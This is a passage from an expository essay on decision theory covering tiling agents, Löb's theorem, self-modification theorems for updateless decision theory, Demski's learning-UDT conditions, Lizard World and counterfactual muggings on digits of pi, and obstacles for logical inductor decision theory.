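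Because the two agents share a proof system, the parent would have to prove, for every act, that if the system proves the act safe, then the act is safe. By Löb's theorem, which also caused trouble in the five-and-ten problem, a consistent system can prove this only for acts that it can already prove safe. So the parent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. *Tiling Agents*, a short encyclopedia entry, uses the term "Löbian obstacle" for this inability to trust.

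The parent may still be able to approve a successor with weaker axioms, since a strong system can sometimes prove that a weaker one's theorems are all true. But that successor could approve only agents with even weaker axioms. Each generation would lose a little of its parent's mathematics, even though no agent had found anything wrong with it.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This makes it possible for a reasoner to trust its later beliefs in general without having worked them out, as logical inductors come to do. Armstrong did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles.

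*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* took a step in that direction for agents that maximize expected utility. Such an agent's utility may depend on an endless sequence of future acts. Because the agent can't list these acts, the attempt identifies them by the program that would produce them, including any programs that program might turn itself into. Demski has lost interest in the purely logical approach. He expects probabilistic results to be strong enough, and he thinks expected utility describes what agents do better than a search for proofs that each act is safe.

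### Policies with the same effect

In their theorems, Demski and colleagues treat a policy as a set of pairs, each an observation and the act the agent would perform after it. Some acts are self-modifying, meaning that they fix what the agent will do after certain other observations. Every self-modifying act has a counterpart that looks the same from the outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron, or only pretend to.

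Any policy π can then be turned into one without self-modification by replacing a self-modifying act with its look-alike, writing into the policy the acts it would have forced, and repeating this until no self-modifying acts remain. The result is the effective policy, written eff(π).

Suppose the woman in counterfactual mugging can take a pill before the toss that will make her pay on tails. One policy is to take the pill but refuse to pay if it somehow leaves her free to choose. The corresponding effective policy is to swallow a harmless pill that looks the same and then pay on tails of her own accord. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases.

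This procedure must always end, and with the same result. Demski and colleagues therefore exclude endless chains of modifications, and conflicting modifications whose outcome depends on which comes first. They also assume that every modification is certain to work. Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the separate class of self-modifying acts. According to his *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), the paper instead gives every act some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He calls this an incremental improvement.

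The main assumption is policy fairness, which requires that policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility under the agent's prior:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | my policy is π₁) = E(u | my policy is π₂).

A world is still fair in this sense if it punishes agents for walking east, because they can walk in another direction, but not if it punishes them for being written in a particular programming language. Some fairness assumption seems unavoidable, since an unfair world could penalize every agent that did not modify itself.

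The proof of Theorem 1 starts with any policy π that includes self-modification. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains no self-modification, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). This means π and eff(π) have the same effective behaviour and, by policy fairness, the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative without self-modification. Because UDT 1.1 chooses the best whole policy, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. It may be indifferent, so the theorem doesn't rule out self-modification.

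Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because UDT 1.1 chooses everything in a single calculation, so the agent never has to rely on its judgement at another time. The woman who has already decided what to do on tails doesn't need a pill that makes her do it, but this shows little about whether she should trust a decision she has yet to make.

### Trust without prediction

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had proposed a stricter standard, the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, a tiling result should allow for the earlier agent being unable to predict what the later one will do. A chess player may be happy to let a grandmaster finish her game because she knows how well grandmasters play, even though she can't predict the next move. If she could predict every move, she could make them herself. Realistic agents are in a similar position toward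 their future selves, because new situations require new thinking.

UDT 1.0 suits this standard better. It chooses an act for its current observation while unsure what it would do after other observations. But in the problem with the red and green buttons, that uncertainty led the agent to earn $5 instead of $10. It pressed red both times because it thought it would probably press red in the other round.

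Now suppose the agent has another option in the first round, which is to press green and modify itself to press green in the second. This option is worth $10, so UDT 1.0 takes it. It modifies itself because it expects its later self would otherwise choose badly.

Theorem 2 excludes such cases by assuming policy coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each of its acts, judged separately, must also look at least as good as the act the agent actually chooses. The agent's effective policy is as good as its actual policy, by policy fairness. Each act in the effective policy must therefore look at least as good as the corresponding act in the actual policy. No act in the effective policy is a self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

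The proof is valid, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to trust itself. Demski and colleagues describe policy coordination as a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They wanted a proof in which the agent reaches that belief by thinking about how it decides.

### The proof for UDT 1.0

Theorem 3 provides such a proof under five assumptions. In what follows, "here" is the observation the agent has just made, and "there" is the one at which a modification would take effect. One of the assumptions, limited self-modification, is that each self-modifying act fixes exactly one act, which is somewhere other than here and is not itself a self-modification. This prevents chains in which one change forces another.

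Fine-grained fairness applies the earlier idea to single acts. Self-modifying to force an act in another situation must have the same expected utility as performing the look-alike in the current situation, given that the agent's policy already includes that act in the other situation. In the buttons example, if the agent sets itself to press green later, that is worth as much as pressing green now and then pressing green later without being forced.

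Knowledge of the decision procedure means the agent is certain it will do whatever UDT 1.0 picks, both here and there, but it doesn't have to know which acts those are. Under action coordination, the agent is also certain that the act that looks best there on its own is part of the best pair of acts, one for here and one for there.

The remaining assumption is called faith in joint argmax, where "argmax" means the option with the highest value. Suppose the agent works out the best pair of acts, one here and one there, and their expected utility. It then considers choosing its best act here while assuming only that it will do "whichever act belongs to the best pair" there, without specifying which act that is. The assumption requires the agent to value this at least as highly as the best pair itself.

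With these assumptions, the proof compares self-modification with a series of alternatives. Each is worth at least as much as the one before it:

| What the agent evaluates | Compared with the row above | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Modifying itself here to force a certain act there | | |
| The look-alike here, given that certain act there | Equal | Fine-grained fairness |
| The best pair of acts, with no self-modification here | At least as good | No pair beats the best pair |
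| The best act here, given whichever act there belongs to the best pair | At least as good | Faith in joint argmax |
| The best act here, given whichever act UDT 1.0 picks there | Equal | Action coordination |
| The best act here, with nothing supposed about there | Equal | Knowledge of the decision procedure |

The "best act here" in the later rows is always one that doesn't modify the agent. The last row is therefore the value of acting normally and leaving the later choice free, and no self-modification has a higher value. The agent reaches this conclusion without identifying its later act, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle, at least on the surface.

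### Knowing the value of an unknown choice

The argument that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged depends mostly on the agent's faith in joint argmax. Suppose the agent with the buttons is now 60% confident that it will press green in the second round. Pressing green in the first round is then worth $6 and pressing red only $2, so the agent would press green both times if left alone. But setting itself to press green later is worth $10, so it modifies itself anyway. It would see no advantage in doing so only if it expected the full $10 without the modification, which would require being certain that it will press green later.

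This agent may know that it follows UDT 1.0 and that UDT 1.0 will pick the press that belongs to the best pair, but under its prior it is uncertain which press that is. It values two green presses at $10 but a green press followed by "whichever press belongs to the best pair" at only $6, so it lacks the faith the theorem requires. Calculating the answer doesn't help, because the agent keeps using the prior it had before it calculated.

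The assumption that the prior already contains the answer is easier to accept for two buttons than for harder problems, where Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent must estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it could predict that choice, though it doesn't have to predict it. An agent that overestimates the value also satisfies the assumption, even if its confidence in its later self is groundless.

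An alternative theorem in the paper's appendix applies the same sort of faith to one act at a time. But it requires the agent to be sure that learning what it does in one situation never changes which act is best in another. No agent could meet this condition with the buttons, because the best button to press, red or green, is the one that matches the other press.

Both versions also need a prior that can describe its own expectations. The probability assignment of Christiano and colleagues can do this without contradiction, but nobody could compute it. Limiting self-modification is also a severe restriction. Demski and colleagues think they could relax it considerably, though probably not completely for agents that learn. An agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never finishes seeing the consequences. They present all these results as mathematical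 sketches.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a note from 2026, claims to replace faith in joint argmax with something an agent could acquire by learning. The note is unsigned, shows no sign of peer review, and appears on the personal website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who gives no surname. Its first result is easy to check against the table. If the agent's faith falls short by some amount, only one row changes, so no self-modification can beat acting normally by more than that amount. The agent that was 60% confident fell short by $4 and gained $4 by modifying itself.

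The note then argues that the shortfall shrinks towards zero on average if the agent faces its problem repeatedly and learns by the bidding scheme in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. This argument requires either extra conditions on how the agent's choices in different situations are related or a commitment by the agent to keep trying every combination of acts. The note acknowledges that an agent that acts only once can't use such a commitment. The longer proofs are better treated as a proposal than as a result until other people have checked them.

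### Different decisions, different correlations

A separate objection to fine-grained fairness is that an earlier self and a later self make different decisions, which may be evidence about different things. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each build a successor. The successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build a machine that never pays, or one that makes updateless decisions using her prior.

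Alice is an evidential agent and gives Bob a 50% chance of building an updateless machine like hers. Two such machines would almost certainly act alike. Paying therefore has an expected value for Alice of −$1 + (0.5 × $10) = $4, while refusing has an expected value of about zero, so her machine would pay.

But Alice thinks her choice of machine gives her no evidence about what Bob builds or what his machine does. If his machine is updateless, it will presumably reason as an updateless machine of hers would and send $10 whatever she builds. The machine that never pays is then worth $5 to her and the updateless one only $4. She builds the one that never pays, so that her successor can't act on correlations that she doesn't share.

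Finnveden assumes neither side can observe or predict what the other does. If Alice and Bob could see each other's machines, the updateless one would be a much better choice. Without such observation, he thinks an evidential agent would want its successor to help those whose choices were correlated with the parent's, and to look for evidence about who they were.

An updateless parent seems to have the same problem, because its decision about what to build is still distinct from the decision its successor will make. Fine-grained fairness rules the problem out by assumption. It would require Alice to value building a machine that must refuse as much as having a free machine that decides to refuse. She values the first at $5 and the second at about nothing, since a free machine's refusal would be a sign that Bob's machine refuses too.

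Demski replies that every tiling argument depends on assumptions, so the useful question is when a procedure tiles. He grants that assuming a later act has the same correlations as an earlier act that would enforce it is a big assumption. But he thinks updateless decision theory needs such an assumption, because the two cases differ only in how the agent arrives at its behaviour. Yudkowsky calls how an agent arrives at its behaviour its "ritual of cognition", and in a fair problem this shouldn't affect the payoff.

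The assumption looks doubtful when the two selves are very different. A person deciding how to program an AI system probably thinks like other people, whereas a superintelligent system facing the corresponding decision a thousand years later may think more like other superintelligent systems, so its choice would be evidence about them. Demski accepts that the theory may need to be generalized. He would count it as a success if an updateless agent didn't tile in such cases but still chose a reasonable successor.

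### Endorsement from a poor prior

Every expected utility in these proofs is calculated from the agent's prior, so the agent's decision whether to keep the procedure depends on that prior too. Even policy fairness is a condition on the agent's beliefs, since it compares policies by their expected utility under the prior. An agent that believes a hidden judge rewards self-modification will want to modify itself, even if the judge doesn't exist. If the judge does exist but the agent's prior assigns that probability zero, the agent will expect to gain nothing by modifying itself.

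Tiling is therefore better at exposing bad procedures than at identifying good ones. Lewis similarly thought that a method's recommendation of itself was not enough to make it trustworthy. A causal agent that wants to rewrite itself before meeting its copy has found a fault in its procedure by its own standards. But if an updateless agent doesn't want to rewrite itself, its procedure may still have a fault that it can't detect using its prior.

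An agent that always takes $5 because it expects to get nothing if it takes the $10 could be following UDT 1.1 perfectly. Under its prior, a policy of taking the $5 is worth $5 and a policy of taking the $10 is worth nothing. If it accepts policy fairness, it also expects to get nothing from rewriting itself to take the $10, so it keeps its procedure and goes on taking the $5.

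## How an agent with a fixed prior learns, and when it fails to

An agent that keeps taking the $5 would do better if it found out what the $10 would bring. It can find out even though it judges every act by a prior that never changes, because its policy can include experiments. Suppose the agent will face the choice 100 times, and its prior gives a 10% chance that taking the $10 brings $10 and a 90% chance that it brings nothing. Taking the $5 every time earns $500. The agent could instead take the $10 once and then stick with whichever option pays more. This policy has an expected value of (0.1 × $1,000) + (0.9 × $495) = $545.50, so an updateless agent with this prior tries the $10. If it gets the money, it takes the $10 in the other 99 rounds too, although it still uses the 10% probability to evaluate its policy.

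Yudkowsky similarly says that, from the updateless point of view, an agent learns by reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. An agent whose prior gave the $10 no chance would never try the experiment, whether or not it updates.

### When an updateless agent acts on what it sees

An updateful agent judges its acts by probabilities updated on everything it has observed. According to Demski and colleagues, an updateless agent will make the same choice as an updateful one if the choice has a negligible effect both on how likely each branch is and on how well the agent does in branches where it observes something else. This condition isn't met in counterfactual mugging, where the choice affects the payoff in another branch, or with the transparent boxes, where it affects how likely the branches are.

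The agent must also have a plan for what it observes. *UDT1.01* calls an observation plannable if the agent could work out in advance how to react to it, and unplanned if the agent couldn't or didn't include it in its policy. For example, a doctor can decide beforehand what to do about a positive test, but not about a disease nobody has imagined.

### A mugging with practice flips

In a version of counterfactual mugging from Demski and colleagues, an updateless agent responds to some of its evidence and ignores the rest. Omega uses a biased coin, and every possible bias is equally likely. He lets the agent watch some practice flips before the real flip. If the real flip lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $100 if it would have paid on heads.

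She learns about the bias from the practice flips. If she has seen h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Carnap's formula with λ = 2. How she should use this probability depends on how Omega makes his prediction.

Suppose he considers only what she would do after the practice flips she actually saw. If those flips make the probability of heads p, a policy of paying after them is worth

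100(1 − p) − 10p = 100 − 110p.

This is positive when p is below 10/11. After nine heads in nine flips, p is 10/11, so she is indifferent. After ten heads in ten flips, p is 11/12, so she should refuse.

She therefore uses the practice flips as an updateful agent would, but she treats the real flip differently. When Omega asks for the money, she knows the coin has landed heads, and an updateful agent who knew this would refuse to pay regardless of what the practice flips had shown.

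Now suppose that Omega averages over all the practice flips she might have seen. On tails, he pays her with a probability equal to the total prior probability of the runs of flips after which she would pay him. If her policy is to pay after a run with prior probability q, Omega's chance of paying her on tails rises by q. Since tails has a prior probability of 0.5, this is worth $50 × q to her and costs her at most $10 × q, so she should pay even after a thousand heads in a row.

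Dividing by q gives the value of paying each time she sees a particular run:

| Practice flips | Probability of heads | Value if Omega considers only these flips | Value if Omega averages over all flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads in 9 | 9/11 | $10.00 | $41.82 |
| 9 heads in 9 | 10/11 | $0 | $40.91 |
| 10 heads in 10 | 11/12 | −$0.83 | $40.83 |

Demski and colleagues conclude that an updateless agent updates on a piece of information exactly when Omega does in its own reasoning. They call the practice flips irrelevant when Omega averages. This is right at these stakes but not at higher ones, because the flips still affect how likely the agent is to have to pay. If Omega asked for $60 instead of $10, the agent should refuse whenever the flips made heads more than 5/6 likely.

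### The same coin every week

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues that an updateless agent can still fail to learn in ways that look like plain mistakes. He begins with the usual counterfactual mugging, where a fair coin has landed tails and the woman pays Omega $100. A week later Omega makes the same offer and tells her that he is using the same flip. He will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, he would have brought her $10,000 in each week that a simulation of her paid on tails.

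Demski assumes that she can afford the payments, that every dollar is worth the same to her, and that she discounts later payments so that the totals are finite. Suppose each week counts for 1% less than the week before. Paying forever then costs her the equivalent of $10,000 on tails and earns her the equivalent of $1 million on heads, so the policy is worth $495,000 under her prior. Refusing forever is worth nothing, and paying only in some weeks is worth something in between. Her reason for paying is the same every week. After a hundred weeks, she has paid $10,000 for the sake of what happens on heads, though she has known all along that the coin landed tails.

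Demski suspects that by then many readers would feel foolish in her place, and more so if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin. But the repetition gives her no new information about the flip, so anyone who thinks she should pay the first time still has no reason to think she should ever stop. As one reader objected, the case resembles a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Dai has no objection to paying every week. Demski later granted that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition.

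### Rewards from Lizard World

A better argument starts from how an agent comes to face a decision problem. Decision theorists usually describe a problem and assume that the agent's prior matches the description. A realistic agent would have existed for some time and gathered strong evidence that it was facing that problem. For an updateless agent, decision theorists must also assume that nothing else in its prior affects what it should do there. Demski thinks that is a large assumption.

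Suppose an agent's prior gives it an even chance of ending up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they greatly reward anyone whose policy is updateful, including in what it prescribes on Earth. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega offers it a counterfactual mugging. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 on Earth, so under the prior it is worth half of that, while a policy of refusing is worth half of the lizards' reward. If that reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent refuses Omega, even though it can see that it is on Earth and that no lizard will ever reward it.

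The lizards' offer is a counterfactual mugging, since the agent gives up something in the actual world for a reward in a world it turned out not to be in. Even if Lizard World has a prior probability of only one in a million, a reward worth $5 billion there is enough to make the agent refuse.

An agent that always takes the $5 has never seen what the $10 would bring, but the agent on Earth doesn't lack evidence. An updateful agent with the same prior would have stopped considering the lizards as soon as it looked around, but the updateless agent still gives them their original weight in its calculation.

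The agent could avoid the problem if its prior contained no such worlds, but it needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar environment. The usual example is the Solomonoff distribution, which gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, and more to those with shorter programs, so it includes many strange worlds. Demski thinks an updateless agent that started with this prior would probably not learn, and would end up obeying "random imperatives from imaginary Lizards".

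### Two standards for learning

Demski defines two conditions to describe what is missing. P_0 is the agent's prior, and P_n is what that prior would become if the agent updated on everything it actually observed up to time n.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time t_n after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility according to P_n.
- **Eventual Learning:** at every time t, the agent follows updateless decision theory with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) increases without bound.

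Eventual Learning allows a delay. Suppose f(t) stays at 0 for the first 52 weeks and is then always 52 weeks behind t. In the endless mugging, the woman hears the result in week 1 and pays $5,200 over 52 weeks. In week 53 she starts using a prior that includes the result, so she stops paying. She still pays when Omega flips a new coin, because the prior she is using doesn't include that coin's result yet. An agent on Earth would likewise stop working for the lizards after a year.

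Learning-UDT is harder to satisfy, because P_0, P_1, P_2 and so on must all eventually recommend the same decisions. In the endless mugging, P_0 recommends paying every week and P_1 recommends always refusing, so no agent can meet the condition there. Demski leaves open whether an ordinary updateless agent could satisfy Learning-UDT with some prior rich enough to learn about problems like counterfactual mugging.

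The conditions don't fix how fast the agent must learn. Demski remarks that a fully updateful agent, which uses P_n at time n, counts as satisfying Learning-UDT even though it isn't updateless. This is right for problems like the patient's choice of medicine, where planning and updating agree, but it doesn't seem right in general under his own definition. If Omega flips a new coin every week, an updateful agent refuses whenever Omega asks for money, though paying each time is better according to P_0. The updateful agent always satisfies Eventual Learning, with f(t) = t. Demski wants slower learning, so that an agent that often meets Omega with new coins learns to pay.

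He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and satisfying it would cost the woman money by her own prior. Paying forever is worth $495,000, and stopping after a year gives up about $293,500 of that. Before the coin lands, she would therefore pay to prevent her later self from stopping, which is the kind of conflict updateless decision theory was meant to remove.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* presents this complaint through an imaginary critic. He says that an updateless agent departs from the best play in its own branch only for a good reason, and that Eventual Learning requires the agent to ignore good reasons. Demski replies that a reason supplied by the prior is good only if the prior is good. The critic answers that an agent must trust its prior, which is the most accurate description of reality it can give.

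Demski answers that an agent can expect its later self to be more accurate, just as the patient expected his doctor to be once she had seen the test result. So an agent can consistently think that its prior is a worse guide than the beliefs it will have next year. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the critic can say that a good policy already uses those later beliefs wherever doing so is best according to the prior. Demski doubts that the prior should determine when to use them.

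### Values that reach into other worlds

An agent may also need to learn what it is supposed to value. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) describes a superintelligent machine that people build to serve human values. The people have narrowed those values to two possibilities, puppies or rainbows, and give them even odds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, while filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Within three seconds of being switched on, the machine will have observed enough to know which possibility is true.

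If each value system assigns value only to outcomes in the world where it is true, the best policy is to look first and then make whatever humans value. This policy is worth (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 90) = 95, while always making rainbows is worth 50.

But the rainbow values might also count rainbows in the world where humans value puppies, and the puppy values might count puppies in the world where humans value rainbows. *Geometric UDT* calls such value systems "nosy neighbors", a name that Demski credits to Diffractor, the author of *UDT1.01*. If they care about both worlds equally, making rainbows everywhere is worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100:

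| Policy | Each value system cares only about its own world | Each cares about both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Make whatever humans value in that world | 95 | 95 |
| Rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 45 | 90 |
| Make whatever humans don't value in that world | 0 | 95 |

The machine now makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies. Under the prior, rainbows made in either world are worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and puppies are worth 0.5 × 90 = 45. The machine learns which world it is in from what it observes, but that no longer affects the comparison.

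The values don't have to be completely nosy for this to happen. Suppose that under each value system, the other world counts for a fraction w of what its own world does. Making rainbows everywhere is then worth 50 + 50w, which exceeds the 95 from looking first if w is above 0.9. If puppies were worth only 10, looking first would be worth 55, and w would only have to be above 0.1. So the machine is most likely to ignore its evidence when one of the possible values is much easier to satisfy than the other.

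Demski argues that a value system can care about a world that doesn't exist, because one world can contain facts about another. In the world where humans value puppies, the rainbow values are false, but they could still count what happens in rainbow world if, for example, someone in puppy world ran a detailed simulation of it. Mathematics is enough if its statements are true or false, because it somewhere includes a description of both worlds, or a good approximation. Even someone who cares only about her own world can have a reason to care what happens in the other, if a being like Omega creates or destroys puppies in her world according to what happens in his simulation of the other.

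One could rule out such value systems by giving them a prior probability of zero. Demski is unwilling to do this because human values may be like that. For example, people who object to torture might well object to it in other universes too.

A reader of Demski's post thought the machine was right to make rainbows everywhere. The reader argued that if neither value system depends on which world the machine is in, it has no reason to find out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees, provided the even odds mean that people want rainbows and puppies equally. But if they want only one of the two and don't know which, a machine that makes rainbows everywhere may ignore everything they care about, even after learning what that is. He thinks the disagreement is about whether an agent should always maximize its explicit estimate of expected utility, as an updateless agent does.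 The reader's position is therefore consistent, but people who built such a machine would have to accept a 50% chance that it gave them nothing they wanted.

### Whether a better prior would help

Dai doubts that these cases reveal a special problem with updateless agents, because a strange prior can mislead any Bayesian. Suppose a man's prior gives a high probability to a God who never intervenes in this life but rewards people after death for not eating apples. He will avoid apples all his life, even though he updates on what he observes. The remedy in both cases seems to be a reasonable prior, which presumably gives such beings little weight. Dai therefore sees the difficulty as part of the philosophical question of what our priors should be, not as a problem about learning.

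Demski accepts that updateful agents have this problem but thinks updateless agents have a second one that is harder to fix. Evidence can lower an updateful agent's probability for a God who cares about apples, if the hypothesis predicts anything the agent can check. A prior that favours simple hypotheses may also give this hypothesis a lower probability because the God needs a complicated description. And someone training the agent can correct its expectations about apples directly. But neither evidence nor feedback changes the weight an updateless agent gives Lizard World in its calculation. A preference for simplicity may not help much either, since Lizard World may be no more complicated than Earth.

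Simplicity may help a little more than that suggests. A hypothesis in which the lizards reward conduct on Earth specifically is more complicated because it has to single out Earth. Demski notes that the lizards might instead reward conduct across a great many worlds. If the utility they can give is limited, arguably less of it would then depend on what happens on Earth. But the lizards could get around this by rewarding only agents who refuse Omega in every other world.

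Dai is right that updating doesn't protect the man from a belief he can test only by dying. His comparison is weaker for Lizard World, which the agent has in effect already tested by finding itself on Earth. An updateful agent can start with an imperfect prior and correct it through experience, but an updateless agent needs a prior that weights every other world correctly from the start.

Another reply is that the imaginary rewards may cancel out, because for every world that rewards updateful behaviour there may be another that punishes it. Suppose a Lizard World with a prior probability of one in a million offers the equivalent of $10 billion for refusing Omega, and an opposite world with a probability of 0.9 in a million takes away the same amount for refusing. The net expected incentive to refuse is $1,000, which is less than the $4,950 expected from paying, so the agent still pays. If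 both amounts were ten times as large, the net incentive would be $10,000, and the agent would refuse.

Demski conceded to the reader who raised this point that he had overstated his case, but he doesn't expect everything to cancel. He now claims that, unless someone has designed a broad prior to deal with the problem, there will probably be many situations in which other possibilities influence the agent more than what it knows about its own branch. Nobody has calculated the balance of such rewards for a realistic prior, so we don't know how often this would happen.

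### Using information and keeping an advantage

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning, argued in February 2024 that the conflict is more fundamental than the choice of prior. Information helps an agent choose better acts, but other agents may be able to exploit the way its acts depend on that information. The agent can't get the full benefit of both using a piece of information and ignoring it.

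His example is the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to be aggressive or give way, and both do terribly if both are aggressive. A careful player might watch her opponent and give way only if he is aggressive. She will always avoid conflict, but an opponent who knows her strategy will be aggressive and win every time. If she instead commits to being aggressive before she learns anything about him, he may give way.

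That commitment is a bet that her prior is right. Suppose winning is worth 10, giving way is worth 0 and a conflict is worth −100 to each player. If she is 95% sure that he will give way whatever she does, being aggressive has an expected value of (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 100) = 4.5, so she commits. If he has the same prior about her, he commits too, and both lose 100. Both would have liked to know more about the other, but each feared that learning more would forfeit the advantage of moving first.

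Soto argues that an agent can't solve this problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is being updateless again. He adds that no rule can separate safe information from dangerous information for every agent, because what is dangerous depends on how others will react, and agents with different priors will disagree about that.

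Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents need not fear information, since knowing something doesn't oblige them to act on it. Soto agreed. His concern is the choice of whether to let an act depend on a piece of information, which an updateless agent must make using its prior. He concludes that updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complicated environments, where they are more likely to have made commitments based on poor beliefs and to fail to coordinate with each other. This prediction is unproven and depends on which environments one averages over.

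Demski is more hopeful about problems that repeat. In the endless mugging, the woman could pay a limited number of times, or in some fraction of the weeks, and so get part of the reward on heads while giving up less on tails than if she always paid. Soto doesn't dispute this, but he points out that each week she still has to choose between acting on what she knows and acting as she would have wanted to beforehand. The two positions are compatible, because spreading the choices over many weeks limits how much she can lose either way without removing the choice she faces each week.

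Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, agreed that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn. She compared this to the problem of traps (mistakes an agent can't undo), which updateful agents also face. Someone who finds an unfamiliar mushroom could eat it to learn whether it is edible, but if it is deadly, they won't live to use what they learned. To be careful, they have to rely on what they already believe about mushrooms, so they may never discover that this one is delicious.

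Researchers who study learning often assume there are no traps, even though they don't believe this about the real world. Without some such assumption, it may not be rational to explore, and there would then be little learning to study. Demski suggests a similar assumption for updateless agents, which would limit how much an agent's actions in one branch can affect what happens in another. The endless mugging would violate this assumption, because the coin's other possible result influences the woman's decisions forever.

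He suspects the assumption may have some independent support. A dependence between branches matters to an agent only if the agent believes in it, as the woman believes that Omega's simulation matches what she would do. An agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many such specific connections at once. This limit might rule out some endless entanglements, but it isn't clear that it would rule out Lizard World, where the agent has to believe in only one connection, between a single reward and everything it does on Earth.

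## Remaining updateless about mathematics

An agent with limited computing power is ignorant of many mathematical facts, and it can learn some of them just by thinking. An updateless agent judges its policy as if it hadn't yet seen how Omega's coin landed. It is less clear whether it should also judge its policy as if it hadn't yet seen the result of its own calculation.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

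Suppose Omega uses a remote digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, he asks the woman for $100. If it is odd, he gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid had it been even. Before she computes the digit, she thinks even and odd are equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 to her, as it was with the coin. She then calculates that the digit is 8, and Omega asks her for the money.

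She could not have predicted a fair coin by thinking longer, but with enough time she could have computed the digit before Omega made his offer. Her probability of 0.5 therefore depended on how much calculating she had done. A prior that fully obeys the laws of probability gives "the digit is even" a probability of 1, because it is a mathematical truth. Under that prior, a policy of paying is worth −$100, so an updateless agent would refuse.

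The digit also couldn't have been odd. A coin that landed tails could have landed heads with little else in the world changed, but the definition of pi settles every digit, so any full description of a world where this one is odd contradicts itself. Omega has a similar difficulty when a digit is odd, because he must then predict what she would do if it were even.

So an updateless agent needs a prior that includes some mathematics but not all of it. She pays if the prior includes arithmetic but not the remote digit, and refuses if it includes the digit. In his essay *coherent care*, Demski says one of the main philosophical questions for supporters of updateless decision theory is which mathematical truths the prior should include. He considers the need for such a prior a real drawback of the theory.

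### Whether to treat the digit like a coin

The main argument for paying is the same as it was for the coin. Before she computes the digit, the woman would give up as much as $4,950 to make sure she pays if it is even. If she would refuse after computing it, her earlier and later selves are in conflict.

Demski's earlier post *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* suggests another argument. Paying for this particular digit brings the woman nothing in the real mathematical universe. But if Omega repeated the game with successive digits of pi, about half would be odd, and someone who always paid when asked would average $4,950 a round. The post therefore proposes an agent that follows whichever strategy does best on average over a series of problems.

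The answer depends on which series the agent considers. If the series includes only the even digits, paying averages −$100, so the agent refuses, even though the digit it faces hasn't changed. Demski notes that the series plays much the same role as a prior. Averaging over it is like pretending not to know which problem in the series one is facing, and someone has to decide how much knowledge to ignore in this way.

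The argument against paying is stronger than it was for the coin. Someone who pays after a coin toss can say she is paying for the sake of an outcome that could have happened. But when the digit is an 8, there is no possible world in which she gets the $10,000.

One proposed compromise is to be updateless about observations but to update on calculations. Such an agent pays when Omega uses a coin and refuses when Omega uses a digit of pi that the agent has already computed. It never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It loses money in the cases that use pi, but a supporter expects these to be rare and thinks the agent could commit in advance to paying if it expected one.

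Soto has several objections to the compromise, and his argument about information and strategic advantage also applies here. He doubts that there is a sharp line between learning by thinking and learning by observing. For example, a woman who reads the digit off a calculator seems to be doing both. Bargaining between agents may have the same structure as a mugging on pi, even if nobody makes Omega's offer. An agent that binds itself in advance must do so before it has thought much, so it may bind itself to something foolish. The compromise is still consistent, but someone who accepts it has to give up the idea that a good decision procedure never leaves its user wanting to bind her later self.

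### Why a logical inductor refuses

The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues give a remote digit sensible odds before anyone computes it, which seems to be the right kind of ignorance. But *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why the natural design, an agent that acts on an inductor's latest prices, fails.

His first obstacle is that an agent can't observe the results of acts it doesn't take. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between $5 and $10, and one very rich trader in its logical inductor keeps betting that taking the $10 would bring almost nothing. The bets are conditional on the agent taking the $10, so they don't count when it takes the $5. No other trader is rich enough to move the price, so the agent believes the bets and takes the $5. The trader then never loses any money, and the agent can go on taking the $5 forever.

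Random trials would expose the trader, but the agent would learn from them only what happens when it acts unpredictably, as in Newcomb's problem. If Garrabrant adds a bonus of up to $100, proportional to the inductor's probability that the agent will take the $5, the agent still learns to take the $10 and misses nearly all of the bonus.

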